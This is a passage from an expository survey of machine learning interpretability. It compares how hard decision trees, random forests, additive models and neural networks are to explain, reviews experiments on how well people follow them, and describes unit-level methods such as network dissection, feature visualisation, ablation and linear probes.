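A *random forest* trains many decision trees on different samples of the data and combines their predictions, often by a majority vote. Each tree is sequential, but the trees can all run at the same time. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) proved in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* that a vote among many trees is in the same difficulty class as a multilayer network on all four questions in the table.

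The vote depends on which leaf the applicant reaches in every tree, so the computer may have to consider every combination of leaves. Two trees with 1,000 leaves each have up to a million combinations, and ten such trees have up to 10³⁰. If the number of trees is small and fixed, the computer can go through the combinations in polynomial time, so every question stays easy except finding the smallest sufficient reason. If the number of trees can grow, the questions remain hard even when no tree exceeds a small fixed size, so by this measure a few deep trees are easier to interpret than many shallow ones.

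Linear models lose their advantage even sooner, in an ensemble of only two, where checking a sufficient reason and finding the smallest change both become hard. The proof uses the *subset-sum problem*, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target. One linear model can test whether a total is at least 100, and another whether it is at most 100. Each model is easy to explain alone, but finding a case that passes both tests means finding numbers in the list that add up to exactly 100.

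A computer could run a forest's trees one after another and get the same vote, so running them at the same time cannot be what makes the forest hard to explain. But the trees share features, so a change in income may move an applicant to a different leaf in many of them, and the effect in each tree depends on the applicant's other features.

Explainable boosting machines, like ordinary tree ensembles, add up the results of many trees, but each group of trees uses only one feature. According to *Additive Models Explained*, if each feature has few possible values, the smallest change and the smallest sufficient reason are easy to find for these models. For ordinary tree ensembles, the same questions are NP-complete and Σ₂ᵖ-complete, respectively. The trees in both kinds of model can run at the same time, so the relevant difference is whether a tree can combine several features.

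### Parallel work and dense exchange

Seet and colleagues draw a similar distinction in computer hardware. They point out that separate processors could each calculate one term of an additive model and exchange nothing until the final sum, so parallel work alone does not make a model harder to interpret. They call clusters of graphics processors "not merely parallel but distributed", because the processors constantly pass large amounts of data to one another. Fast connections make it practical to train densely connected networks. They argue that with slower connections, engineers would have to design models that do more of their computation locally, and that these models would be easier to interpret.

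The first part of this argument is convincing, since the curves of an additive model are the same whether a computer calculates them at the same time or one after another. The second part is less convincing. The trees in a random forest exchange almost no information while they run, yet a large forest is hard to explain. Limited communication between the parts is not enough to make a model interpretable if the parts all depend on the same features and a vote combines their outputs.

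Seet and colleagues view forests more favourably, partly because software can calculate exact Shapley values for them efficiently. This is consistent with the proofs about voting. The Shapley value of a sum is the sum of the Shapley values, so if a forest outputs an average, software can calculate the values for each tree separately. A majority vote adds a cut-off, so the calculation can no longer be split by tree.

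### What a tree leaves out

Sokol and Vogt's claim still has a good defence, which is that a tree, unlike an additive model, can skip features. The loan score adds only three numbers, but a realistic additive model may add thousands.

Removing the sequence from a decision tree helps to show what skipping contributes. In *Collapsing the Decision Tree*, Alb (2021) observes that a tree could test two features at each node instead of one, or three, or all of them. If it tests all of them, the tree collapses to a single node with a branch for every combination of values in the training data. Alb calls the result a *concurrent data predictor*. In its simplest form, it compares a new case with every past case, counts the features that match, and predicts the most common outcome among the past cases with the most matches. This is close to the *nearest-neighbour* method, which predicts from the most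 similar past cases.

Alb tested several versions on images of handwritten digits, using six pixels per image and only 24 training images. The versions were right 60% to 62% of the time, compared with 55% for an ordinary decision tree and 25% for random guesses. In another test, the simplest version's lead over the tree shrank from 1.5 percentage points with three training images to almost nothing with 192. With enough data, every combination of values has its own past cases, so the order of the questions no longer matters.

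Alb measured accuracy and did not study explanations, but the loan rule shows how flattening would affect them. The flattened tree has eight branches, one for each possible applicant. The branch for an applicant with a past default, a stable income and no debt correctly leads to refusal. But it lists all three facts, and a reader would have to compare it with three other branches to discover that the default alone was enough. The flattened model can still explain a decision in a different way, by showing the most similar past applicants.

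Sorting an additive model's terms can recover some of the benefit of skipping. The readmission model of Caruana and colleagues has 4,456 terms, but they report that often fewer than 100 are relevant to any one patient. A doctor can start with the largest contributions and stop when the rest are negligible.

A reader who reaches a leaf of a tree knows that the rest of the tree cannot change the prediction, but a doctor who stops partway down this list has no such guarantee. If the other 4,356 terms each added 0.001, they would raise a typical patient's risk of readmission from 9% to about 88%. In practice, positive and negative terms will largely cancel out, but the doctor cannot tell this from the top of the list. A computer can sometimes provide the guarantee by calculating how far the remaining terms could move the total, as the program for neural additive models does.

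## How well do people follow each kind of model in experiments?

Trees and additive models are both easy for a computer to explain on several measures, but that does not show that people can follow them. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to work through a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network by hand.

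### Working out predictions by hand

Participants saw the three models in random order and did two tasks with each. First, they worked out the model's yes-or-no output for a given set of numbers, which directly tests simulatability. Then one of the numbers changed slightly, and they worked out the new output. Slack and colleagues call the ability to do this second task "what if" local explainability.

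The models used artificial data with two, three or five unnamed features, so participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Participants saw the tree as a flow chart and the logistic regression as a worksheet. On the worksheet, they multiplied each feature by its weight, added up the results and a constant, and converted the total into a number between 0 and 1. The network had a similar worksheet for each unit, with one page per layer. In the second task, participants could see their earlier calculations but had no blank spaces for new ones.

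Slack and colleagues analysed the answers of the 930 people who passed a simple addition check and said they had fully tried to answer correctly. Guessing would have given about 465 correct answers on each task.

| Model | Original output correct | Output after the change correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
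| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

Participants did better with the tree than with either other model on each task, and the differences were statistically significant. They did better with logistic regression than with the network on the second task, but not clearly on the first. If everyone either knew the answer or guessed, about 504 people could work out the tree's original output, compared with 254 for the logistic regression and 182 for the network. By the same estimate, nearly half the participants could not work out even the tree's original output.

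People gave 499 correct answers about the network, which was not significantly better than chance after Slack and colleagues corrected for the 28 statistical tests they had considered. Without the correction, the p-value would be about 0.03, so a small number of people may have understood how the change affected the network.

The network's size is unclear because the text describes one hidden layer of three units, but a screenshot of the worksheet shows two such layers. With two input features, one hidden layer requires 9 multiplications and two require 18. The logistic regression requires two, so the network was several times more work in either case.

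The screenshot also shows why the second task was hard. The participant has to say what happens when the first feature changes from −85 to −89. The totals for the three units in the second layer were −0.83, −221.19 and −85.06, so all three units returned zero and the output depended only on a constant. The totals stay below zero after the change, so the answer is still "no". A participant could work this out without repeating the calculation, but only by noticing that every unit in the layer returned zero and that the change was too small to raise any total above zero. In a logistic regression, the same change would alter the total by −4 times one weight.

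### Counting operations

Slack and colleagues wanted a measure of effort that would apply to any model, so they counted the operations a computer performs to make one prediction. For a tree, each test takes three operations: looking up the node, checking whether it is a leaf, and comparing the feature with the threshold. The leaf itself takes two. A path with d tests therefore takes

3d + 2

operations, which is 17 for a path of five tests and 32 for a path of ten. The count depends on the length of the path, so it matches the version of simulatability that Lipton based on a single prediction. For a logistic regression or a network, it is the same for every input because the model skips nothing.

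Participants took longer when a model needed more operations, and some spent over 30 minutes on a network. They also became less accurate as the number of operations rose in trees, but accuracy showed no clear trend within logistic regressions or networks. Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with more than about 100 operations. But only the networks were that large, so the difficulty could come from the number of operations or from something else about networks. Logistic regressions and networks hardly overlapped in number of operations, so it is also hard to separate the effects of size and model type when comparing them.

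The measure also treats all operations as equally hard. Most people can see at a glance whether −80 is below −64, but multiplying −85 by −2.42 takes effort or a calculator. The tree needed only comparisons, while the other models needed arithmetic, so the tree's advantage may have little to do with its sequential structure. The layouts also differed. In the second task, participants could trace a new path through the flow chart as easily as the first, but the worksheets had no space for redoing the sums.

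The last calculation was unnecessary. Participants calculated 1/(1 + 2.7⁻ᵗ), where t is the total, and answered "yes" if the result was at least 0.5, which happens exactly when t is at least 0. A points system such as the loan score has no such calculation, and people would probably find it easier than this logistic regression.

The gap between logistic regression and the network is more informative about concurrency. People predicted the effect of a change better with the logistic regression, although both models use all their features at once and the worksheets had the same format, so concurrency alone cannot explain the difference. The network also had more calculations, layers and interactions between features, and the experiment does not show which of these mattered.

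### Rules against weights

A later comparison used models closer in size and found that neither format was consistently better. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 340 people to predict how a neural network would classify wines or mushrooms from six features, after excluding another 300 who failed a comprehension test. One group learned from a decision tree with two or three levels of tests, another from a logistic regression with three or six weights, and a third saw both formats. Each explanation agreed with the network on 90% of the cases.

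Participants made 40 predictions and then tried 40 times to change the network's prediction by altering one feature. They could see the explanation in half of these trials and had to rely on memory in the rest. The main differences between the formats were:

| Task | Tree | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting for mushrooms, explanation visible | 78.7% | 65.6% |
| Predicting for wine, from memory | 63.9% | 72.3% |
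| Changing the prediction for wine | 26.8% | 43.6% |

When people who had learned from a tree could no longer see the explanation, their accuracy fell from 78.7% to 63.9% for mushrooms and from 74.8% to 63.9% for wine. People who had learned from weights did about as well from memory as with the explanation visible.

The results also depended on the data. Bin Rawshan and colleagues point out that the features of wine relate more linearly to its classification than those of mushrooms do, which suits a model that adds them up. The mushroom tree also had two fewer leaves than the wine tree. Within each format, the larger version was not significantly harder than the smaller one.

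### How people use a tree or a set of weights

To find out how people reasoned, Bin Rawshan and colleagues had earlier asked 24 students to think aloud. With weights, some students estimated the sum by focusing on the largest terms. Others ignored the exact weights and considered only whether each feature was high or low and which class it favoured. With a tree, they followed the path, but some recalled the wrong feature or threshold when they had to do this from memory.

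The researchers turned these strategies into a computer simulation of a reader, called CoXAM. In its memory, the strength of each fact is

ln(1/√t₁ + 1/√t₂ + …)

where t₁, t₂ and so on are the times since the reader used the fact, with adjustments for noise and for confusion with similar facts. The simulated reader recalls a fact only if its strength exceeds a threshold, so practice helps and delay hurts.

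The simulation stores one fact for each weight and three for each node of a tree: the feature, the threshold and where each branch leads. Recalling a path with three tests therefore takes nine facts plus the label at the leaf. If the reader had an independent 90% chance of recalling each of these ten items, they would remember the whole path only 35% of the time. A reader can still add up the other weights after forgetting one, but can't get past a forgotten test to reach a leaf.

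The simulation also estimates how hard a decision is once the reader has the facts. For weights, the strength of the evidence is

e = |w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ| / (|w₁x₁| + … + |wₙxₙ|)

where each w is a weight and each x a feature value. It is 1 if every term favours the same decision and 0 if the terms cancel out. The lower the value, the more the reader has to guess. Under the loan score, an applicant with a stable income, no debt and no past default has e = 1. If the same applicant has debt, the income and debt terms cancel, so e = 0 and the simulated reader can only guess. The loan tree approves this applicant after two simple questions.

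CoXAM then chooses the strategy with the best balance between expected accuracy and time. Its average accuracy on predictions closely matched the participants' across 12 conditions, with a correlation of 0.91. For changing a prediction, the correlation was 0.72. Because Bin Rawshan and colleagues fitted the simulation to each participant's answers, the match shows only that people could be reasoning this way.

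The simulation helps explain the tree's poor result on changing predictions for wine. An attempt counted as successful only if it changed the network's prediction, not just the tree's. When the simulated reader moved a feature across one of the tree's thresholds, the tree's prediction changed 61% of the time but the network's only 33%. For rough estimates based on weights, the figures were 56% and 50%. Participants may therefore have read the tree correctly but failed because its predictions often differed from the network's near the thresholds. They were also told to make the smallest change that would work, which left little margin for error.

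### The arithmetic in a logistic model

Even specialists have trouble with the curve that logistic regression uses to convert a total into a probability. In *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024) tested 36 AI researchers and practitioners from their own company, JPMorgan Chase. Participants saw a two-feature model's weights, an input and the resulting output. They then had to say whether changing one feature would raise or lower the output, and by roughly how much.

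The second question is hard because a weight in a logistic regression does not correspond to a fixed change in probability. A weight of 1.61 means that increasing the feature by one unit multiplies the odds by about five. That one-unit increase raises a 10% risk by 26 percentage points, to about 36%, and a 25% risk by 37.5 points, to about 62.5%.

For comparison, Dervovic and colleagues replaced the curve with a straight line that stops at 0 and 1. The same weight then adds 31 percentage points to either risk. Participants did not know what kind of model they were looking at or that the two versions were related.

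Participants could usually tell the direction of the change with both the logistic and straight-line versions, and did slightly better with the straight line. Most answers about the size of the change were correct for the straight-line version, but few were correct for the logistic version, where the most common answer was "don't know". The 95% confidence interval for the difference in success rates was 23 to 50 percentage points.

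Both versions had two features and the same layout, and both used all their inputs at once, so people can follow concurrent processing when the arithmetic is simple. The curve also creates an interaction, since one feature's effect on the probability depends on the risk from the other. The experiment does not show whether participants struggled with this interaction or just with calculating odds.

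In *How Simple Can It Get?* (Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar, 2026), 36 respondents saw the same financial models as an equation, a rule giving the direction of each effect, a scorecard and a count of warning signs. All four formats are concurrent, meaning they combine several features at once. When asked how a given condition affected the prediction, respondents answered correctly 92% to 100% of the time. The question was too easy to separate the formats, but the results confirm that people can read the direction of an effect from a concurrent model.

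### Intermediate results

Readers may have more trouble when they have to carry results from one step to the next. Lage, Chen and colleagues studied this in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), using sets of if-then rules about the food preferences and medical treatment of imaginary aliens. They recruited 900 people for six experiments and analysed responses from the 367 who met their criteria, mainly by passing practice questions.

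The experiments varied three kinds of complexity. Defining new concepts slowed readers most, with five concepts taking them around 20 seconds longer than one. Greater length added about 10 seconds, and repeating the same conditions in several rules added a few seconds at most. These effects were similar for the food and medical versions. None of the three had a significant effect on accuracy, possibly because participants were told to put accuracy before speed. Participants were least accurate on questions about whether a change to the input would alter the result.

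Lage and colleagues found that participants were 8 to 13 seconds slower with named concepts than with the conditions written out, although the researchers had expected names to help. In the loan rule, for example, a bank could define "secure" as having a stable income or no debt, then approve applicants who are secure and have no past default. Without the named concept, the rule would repeat "a stable income or no debt" wherever that condition applies.

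A named concept resembles a hidden unit in a neural network, because the reader has to work out its value before using it in another step. The result is therefore some evidence that dependence between steps makes models harder to follow. But each definition also added a line to the explanation, and Lage and colleagues suggest that this may have made it harder to scan. They did not test trees or networks, so the 20 seconds cannot be used to predict how hard either is to follow.

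### Trees with and without early exits

Keller and colleagues' experiment comes closest to isolating one part of what trees do. Participants learned to classify vehicles approaching a military checkpoint as hostile or not, using one of three formats. With the fast-and-frugal tree, the user can reach a classification after any of three questions: whether the vehicle has several occupants, whether it is slowing down and whether there are other signs of a threat. The complete tree has the same questions in the same order, but the user always has to answer all three. The third format is a table of the eight possible combinations of answers.

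All three formats classify every vehicle identically. Participants learned the fast-and-frugal tree fastest, applied it most accurately under time pressure and recalled it best in a surprise test, all by large margins. Their recall of the tree also depended less on how good they were with statistics.

Both trees are sequential, so asking questions in sequence cannot explain why people did better with one of them. Early exits are a more likely reason. Like the loan tree, the fast-and-frugal tree takes an average of 1.75 questions if all combinations are equally common, while the complete tree always takes three. But the complete tree is also larger, with seven tests and eight leaves instead of three tests and four leaves. This gave participants more to learn and remember, so the benefit of the fast-and-frugal tree may come from its smaller diagram as well as from skipping questions.

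### Slower reading and repeated mistakes

People may learn more from a decision tree even when they dislike it. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2025), 30 participants directed a simulated self-driving car through a city with roadblocks. At each junction, the car suggested a direction and justified it with a sentence, a picture with the important areas highlighted, or a decision tree. About 30% of the suggestions were wrong, and the explanations for these contained a clue, such as a reference to the weather.

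Participants liked sentences most and trees least, and took longest to consider the trees. They accepted less bad advice with sentences than with pictures. But after a mistake, they were less likely to make another one immediately if the explanation was a tree. Silva and colleagues suggest that the tree made it easier to see what had gone wrong, but the extra time people spent reading it could also explain the result. This result is based on the share of mistakes that came one after another, so it does not show that trees led to the fewest mistakes overall.

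The researchers wrote the explanations by hand, and the car found its routes with a search algorithm. The experiment therefore compared ways of presenting reasons, not models that process information differently. Participants also did not perform best with the format they liked most.

### Separating order from size, layout and arithmetic

None of these comparisons isolates the order of processing:

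| Comparison | Same predictions | Similar size | Same layout | Same kind of arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree and logistic regression, Slack and colleagues | On the test data | No | No | No |
| Logistic regression and network, Slack and colleagues | On the test data | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tree and weights, Bin Rawshan and colleagues | No | Roughly | No | No |
| Logistic and straight-line models, Dervovic and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | No |
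| Short and complete trees, Keller and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The earlier studies of rule lists do not fill the gap, because the models they compared had different contents. A better experiment could use the loan rule, which gives the same decisions as a series of tests or as a score. Both versions would fit on a worksheet with three lines:

| Question | Tests | Points |
|---|---|---|
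| Past default? | If yes, refuse | If yes, −2 |
| Stable income? | If yes, approve | If yes, +1 |
| Debt? | If yes, refuse; if no, approve | If yes, −1 |

In the points version, a total of 0 or more means approval. The reader can stop at the same places in both versions, because a past default still guarantees refusal, and a stable income without a past default still guarantees approval. The worksheet would mark these stopping points so that readers didn't have to work them out.

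The experimenters would vary three things independently:

1. Participants either apply the tests or add up the points.
2. They either stop as soon as the decision is certain or record all three answers first.
3. The applicant's details appear either one at a time or all together.

This gives eight versions with the same decisions, the same questions and nearly the same layout. If order itself helps, people should do better when the details appear one at a time, even if they have to record all of them. If skipping details helps, people should do better when they can stop early, with both tests and points. If the advantage of trees comes from avoiding arithmetic, people should do better with tests whether or not they can stop early. The experimenters would need to repeat the comparison with longer rules, because most people can keep three facts in mind in any format.

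A second comparison could isolate the effect of interaction between features. It would use two trees, each with two yes-or-no features, a and b, and a number at each of its four leaves. In the first tree, the numbers would be 0, 1, 1 and 2, so changing a from no to yes would always add 1. In the second, they would follow the exclusive-or rule (0, 1, 1 and 0), so the same change would add 1 when b is no and subtract 1 when b is yes. Participants would study one tree and then predict from memory the effect of changing a in several cases. The trees would have the same size, layout and order of questions, so a difference in accuracy would be evidence that interaction itself makes a model harder to understand.

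## What can be learned by studying one unit or one layer at a time?

The experiments with people mainly concern the first part of Sokol and Vogt's claim, that a tree's predictions are easy to follow. The second part is that people can still get "a glimpse" of how a neural network works because its layers operate independently. Sokol and Vogt support this with two studies of individual units, but how much such studies reveal depends on the sense in which the parts of a network are independent.

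### Two kinds of independence

The units in a layer of an ordinary network all receive the same inputs and don't depend on each other's results, so a computer can calculate them in any order or all at once. Layers are independent in a weaker sense, because each receives only what earlier layers pass on. If a researcher saves the output of the fifth layer, the later layers can finish the prediction without the original image. This *independence of computation* makes networks convenient to study, because researchers can record, change or remove the output of any part without directly changing the others.

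A part has *independence of function*, a stronger property, if a person can describe what it contributes without mentioning the other parts. The small network that checks loan paperwork has the first kind of independence but not the second. It flags an application if h₁ − 2h₂ is at least 1, where h₁ counts the documents that list a job and h₂ is 1 only if both documents do.

Neither unit depends on the other's result. If the bank removes h₂, it wrongly flags applicants whose two documents both list a job. But if it has already removed h₁, it flags nobody, and removing h₂ as well changes no decision. The role of h₂ is to cancel h₁, so nobody can describe its contribution without referring to h₁.

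In most complex systems, the parts are partly independent of each other. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, described many such systems as *nearly decomposable*. *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences* (2012) explains that, under Simon's definition, each component behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in aggregate in the long run. Simon's example was heat in an insulated building whose rooms contain cubicles. Cubicles in the same room soon reach the same temperature, while heat passes slowly through the walls between rooms. Predicting a room's temperature over a day therefore requires the average temperature of the neighbouring rooms, but not the temperature of every cubicle in them.

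An additive model is fully decomposable, but a layer in a densely connected network does not resemble one of Simon's components, such as a room whose parts exchange heat quickly with each other and slowly with the rest of the building. The units in a layer do not affect each other during their step, but each can affect every unit in the next layer. A layer's position in the calculation gives no reason to expect it to have a separate function. Training may still produce units or layers with separate functions, and researchers have looked for them in several ways.

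### Matching units to concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, the first of the two studies that Sokol and Vogt cite, measured how closely units match concepts that people can name. In the networks they tested, each unit is a filter that scans an image and produces a map of where it responds. The method has three steps:

1. Collect images with labels for individual pixels or whole pictures. The collection covers 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, objects and scenes.
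2. Run every image through the network and record each unit's map. Mark the regions where the unit's output is in its top 0.5%.
3. Compare the marked regions with the labelled regions for every concept.

The comparison uses a score called *intersection over union*:

score = (pixels in both regions) / (pixels in either region)

The method adds up the pixels over the whole collection. A unit counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score is above 0.04.

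This threshold is low. Suppose a unit marks 1,000 pixels, lamps cover 3,000, and 300 pixels are in both regions. The score is 300/(1,000 + 3,000 − 300), or 0.08, which is twice the threshold. Yet 70% of what the unit marks is not a lamp, and the unit misses 90% of the lamp pixels, so "lamp detector" is only a rough description of it. Bau and colleagues found that using a different threshold changed the number of detectors but not which networks had the most.

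In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) had people check the automatic labels for units in a version of AlexNet, an early image network, trained to recognise places. Raters first confirmed which units had a valid description written by a person, then judged whether the automatic labels for those units also fitted.

| Layer | Units | Units with a valid description | Colours and textures | Parts, objects and scenes | Automatic labels accepted |
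|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 57 | 55 | 2 | 37% |
| 2 | 256 | 126 | 98 | 26 | 56% |
| 3 | 384 | 247 | 108 | 137 | 54% |
| 4 | 384 | 258 | 91 | 158 | 59% |
| 5 | 256 | 194 | 35 | 151 | 71% |

The few remaining units responded to materials. The table supports Sokol and Vogt's remark that a network's layers form a hierarchy, because colours and textures dominate the first two layers and objects dominate the last. It also shows that labelling units gives only a limited view of the network. About a quarter of the units in the fifth layer had no valid description, and raters rejected 29% of the automatic labels for the rest.

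### Rotating the axes

Single units might match concepts only because almost any combination of units would. To test this, Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the axes of the fifth layer, so that each of the 256 new units was a weighted combination of the old ones. Replacing s and e with s + e and s − e, as in the earlier example of students and self-employed applicants, is a simple case of the same kind of operation, apart from scale.

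The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. The predictions stayed the same, because the next layer can begin by reversing the rotation. If f(x) is the output of the fifth layer, Q is the rotation and g is the rest of the network, then

g(Qᵀ(Qf(x))) = g(f(x))

Accuracy hardly suffered even when Zhou and colleagues retrained the later layers from scratch, reaching 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it.

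The original and rotated networks have the same layers, combine their inputs concurrently and give the same predictions. Yet single units in the original match five times as many concepts, so concurrency cannot explain the difference. The result also shows that training tends to align concepts with single units although the task does not require it. How strongly it does so depends on the training method. For example, *batch normalisation*, a common technique that rescales each unit's outputs during training, greatly reduced the number of detectors but slightly raised accuracy.

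### Pictures of what a unit responds to

Network Dissection can only find concepts on its list. *Feature visualisation* avoids this limit by generating an image that makes a unit respond strongly. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) explains the procedure. The computer starts with random noise and calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the unit's output. It then adjusts the pixels slightly to raise the output, and repeats this many times.

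If researchers search for an image that excites a unit and set no other constraints, they usually get a fine-grained pattern that means nothing to a person. They therefore penalise sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, or look for an image that still excites the unit after small shifts and rotations. These constraints make the images clearer, but the images then partly reflect the researchers' choices.

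A single clear picture can mislead. One picture in *Feature Visualization* suggested that a unit responds to the tops of dogs' heads. When the researchers generated several different pictures for the same unit, some had no eyes, but all shared the texture of fur. Photographs confirmed this, and one that activated the unit showed a spoon with a similar texture and colour. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars. Olah and colleagues took such mixtures as a sign that single neurons may be the wrong parts to study.

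The second study that Sokol and Vogt cite, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018), uses these pictures as labels. For a photograph of a Labrador, its display replaces the numbers of the active units with pictures of floppy ears, snouts and fur. It also estimates each unit's contribution to the prediction by multiplying the unit's output by the rate at which the "Labrador" score rises with that output. If the output is 2 and the score rises by 0.3 for each increase of 1 in the output, the estimated contribution is 0.6.

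This calculation treats the network as if it were additive near the current input. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that interactions could make such estimates unreliable, though they did not expect this to be a serious problem for adjacent layers or high-level concepts. A layer can also have tens of thousands of neurons if each position in the image counts separately, so they grouped neurons that respond together, but each new image needed new groups. They demonstrated their methods on GoogLeNet, which they chose because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful.

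### Can people use the pictures?

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether pictures help people predict how a unit will respond. Participants saw reference images for a unit in GoogLeNet, then chose which of two photographs would excite it more. They were right 82% of the time with generated pictures, compared with 50% for guessing. With ordinary photographs that excite the unit strongly, they were right 92% of the time and answered almost four seconds faster.

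In their favour, the generated pictures worked about as well for randomly chosen units as for ones researchers had picked as good examples. But only ten people took part in the main experiment, and their task was as easy as possible because the photographs they chose between were among those that activated the unit most and least.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the test with over 1,900 people and 767 units from nine networks. None of the networks had units that were easier to interpret than GoogLeNet's, although the largest had 13 times as many parameters and some were trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. The researchers had expected larger networks to be easier to interpret, because a network with more units has less need to store several concepts in each. With photographs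 as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every network, but their accuracy dropped sharply on less extreme images. People can therefore often recognise what excites a unit most without knowing how it responds to an ordinary image.

### Removing units

Labels and pictures don't show what the rest of a network does with a unit's output. To find out, researchers ablate the unit by setting its output to zero and measure how much worse the network performs.

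Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used ablation to ask whether units with an obvious meaning matter most. For each unit they calculated

selectivity = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

where μ₁ is the unit's average output for the class that excites it most, and μ₂ is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 9 for cats and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. One that responds equally to every class has a selectivity of 0.

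The more selective units were no more important than the others. In a network for handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In a network for small photographs it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage, mainly in the early layers. Morcos and colleagues warned that studying highly selective units could be misleading, but they measured selectivity for classes such as "cat" and left open whether the same holds for features such as fur.

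Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) showed in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that overall accuracy can hide a unit's importance. They removed a unit that responds to beds from a network that recognises 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on bedrooms fell by 15 percentage points and on youth hostels by 23. These results are compatible because a drop of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers the average by just 0.06 points. Removing selective units also lowered accuracy in the worst-affected class more than removing other units did.

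In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) extended this to groups of units. They ranked the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of another place-recognition network by their importance for recognising ski resorts. The top four responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Units left in the layer | Ski resorts against other places | All 365 kinds of place |
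|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the top 4 | 64.0% | – |
| All but the top 20 | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the top 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Guessing would give 50% in the middle column and 0.27% in the last one. The other classes showed a similar pattern. On average, removing a class's top 20 units reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 points.

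This is good evidence that recognizing each class depends mostly on a few units, and that people can name what some of them detect. But classes share units. With 365 classes and 20 important units for each, an average unit is important for about 14 classes. Bau and colleagues found that the units important to many classes also matched concepts best. A snow detector can therefore have a clear meaning, while its effect on a prediction depends on what the other units detect.

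A second experiment in the same paper shows this dependence. The researchers studied a network that generates pictures of churches and switched on 20 units associated with doors. Switching them on at a sensible place on a building produced a door whose size and style suited the surroundings, but switching them on in the sky or on a tree produced no door. Later layers evidently use the door signal only in a suitable context.

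### Spare parts

Ablation can also miss important units. Suppose either of two snow detectors is enough for a network to recognise a ski resort. Removing one has no effect, so a researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) suggests that such redundancy may explain some of the conflicting results. It also points out that removing a unit from a trained network cannot show whether the network needed to learn that kind of unit.

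Leavitt and Morcos therefore trained networks with a penalty that discouraged class selectivity. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), their results showed that networks do not need selective units, and that learning them sometimes reduces performance. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports, however, that class selectivity is important for learning in the first passes through the data.

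These findings fit the rotation experiment. A network can often do the same job whether or not its concepts line up with single units, so a researcher who finds readable units in one network can't assume that another network will have them.

### Reading a layer with a probe

If a concept is spread across many units, researchers can look for it in the whole layer. A *linear probe* is a simple model that predicts some property of the input from a layer's outputs, while the network itself stays fixed:

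p = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + c

Here h₁ to hₙ are the outputs of the layer's units. Training on examples sets the weights w and the constant c, and the probe's output is "yes" if p is above a threshold. Alain and Bengio proposed this method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) and, as Morcos and colleagues note, found that the class of an image becomes easier to read from deeper layers.

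Probes can find concepts that no single unit represents, such as "student" in the pair u₁ = s + e and u₂ = s − e. However, a successful probe shows only that the information is present. If the next layer gives u₂ a weight of zero, the network treats students and self-employed applicants identically, because both have u₁ = 1. The probe still identifies every student correctly, even though the distinction has no effect on the prediction.

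In *Amnesic Probing* (2021), Elazar and colleagues removed information about a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a language model's internal representation and measured the effect on the model's predictions. How easily a probe could find a property did not indicate how much the model relied on it.

Researchers can also add a direction to a layer's output, a method called *activation steering*. If the model's behaviour then changes in the expected way, later layers must be sensitive to that direction, but the change does not necessarily show how the network normally uses it. Seet and colleagues treat steering as a form of control that does not require understanding the mechanism.

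### Deleting and reordering layers

A more drastic test is to remove a whole layer. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016), Veit, Wilber and Belongie compared two designs for image networks. In the older design, VGG, each layer replaces the output of the one before. In a *residual network*, each block of layers adds its result to a running total:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + fₖ(xₖ)

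Removing any one layer from a trained VGG network reduced its accuracy to about the level of guessing, but removing a single block from a residual network with 54 blocks usually made almost no difference. Errors in the residual network increased gradually as more blocks were removed or reordered.

Their explanation is that information can either pass through a block or go around it, so three blocks provide 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 routes from input to output, and removing one block leaves four. A VGG network has only one route, so removing a layer breaks it. The running total also brings residual networks closer to Simon's description, since each block depends on earlier ones only through their combined result. But this total is a long list of numbers, which can carry far more detail about the earlier blocks than an average temperature does about a room.

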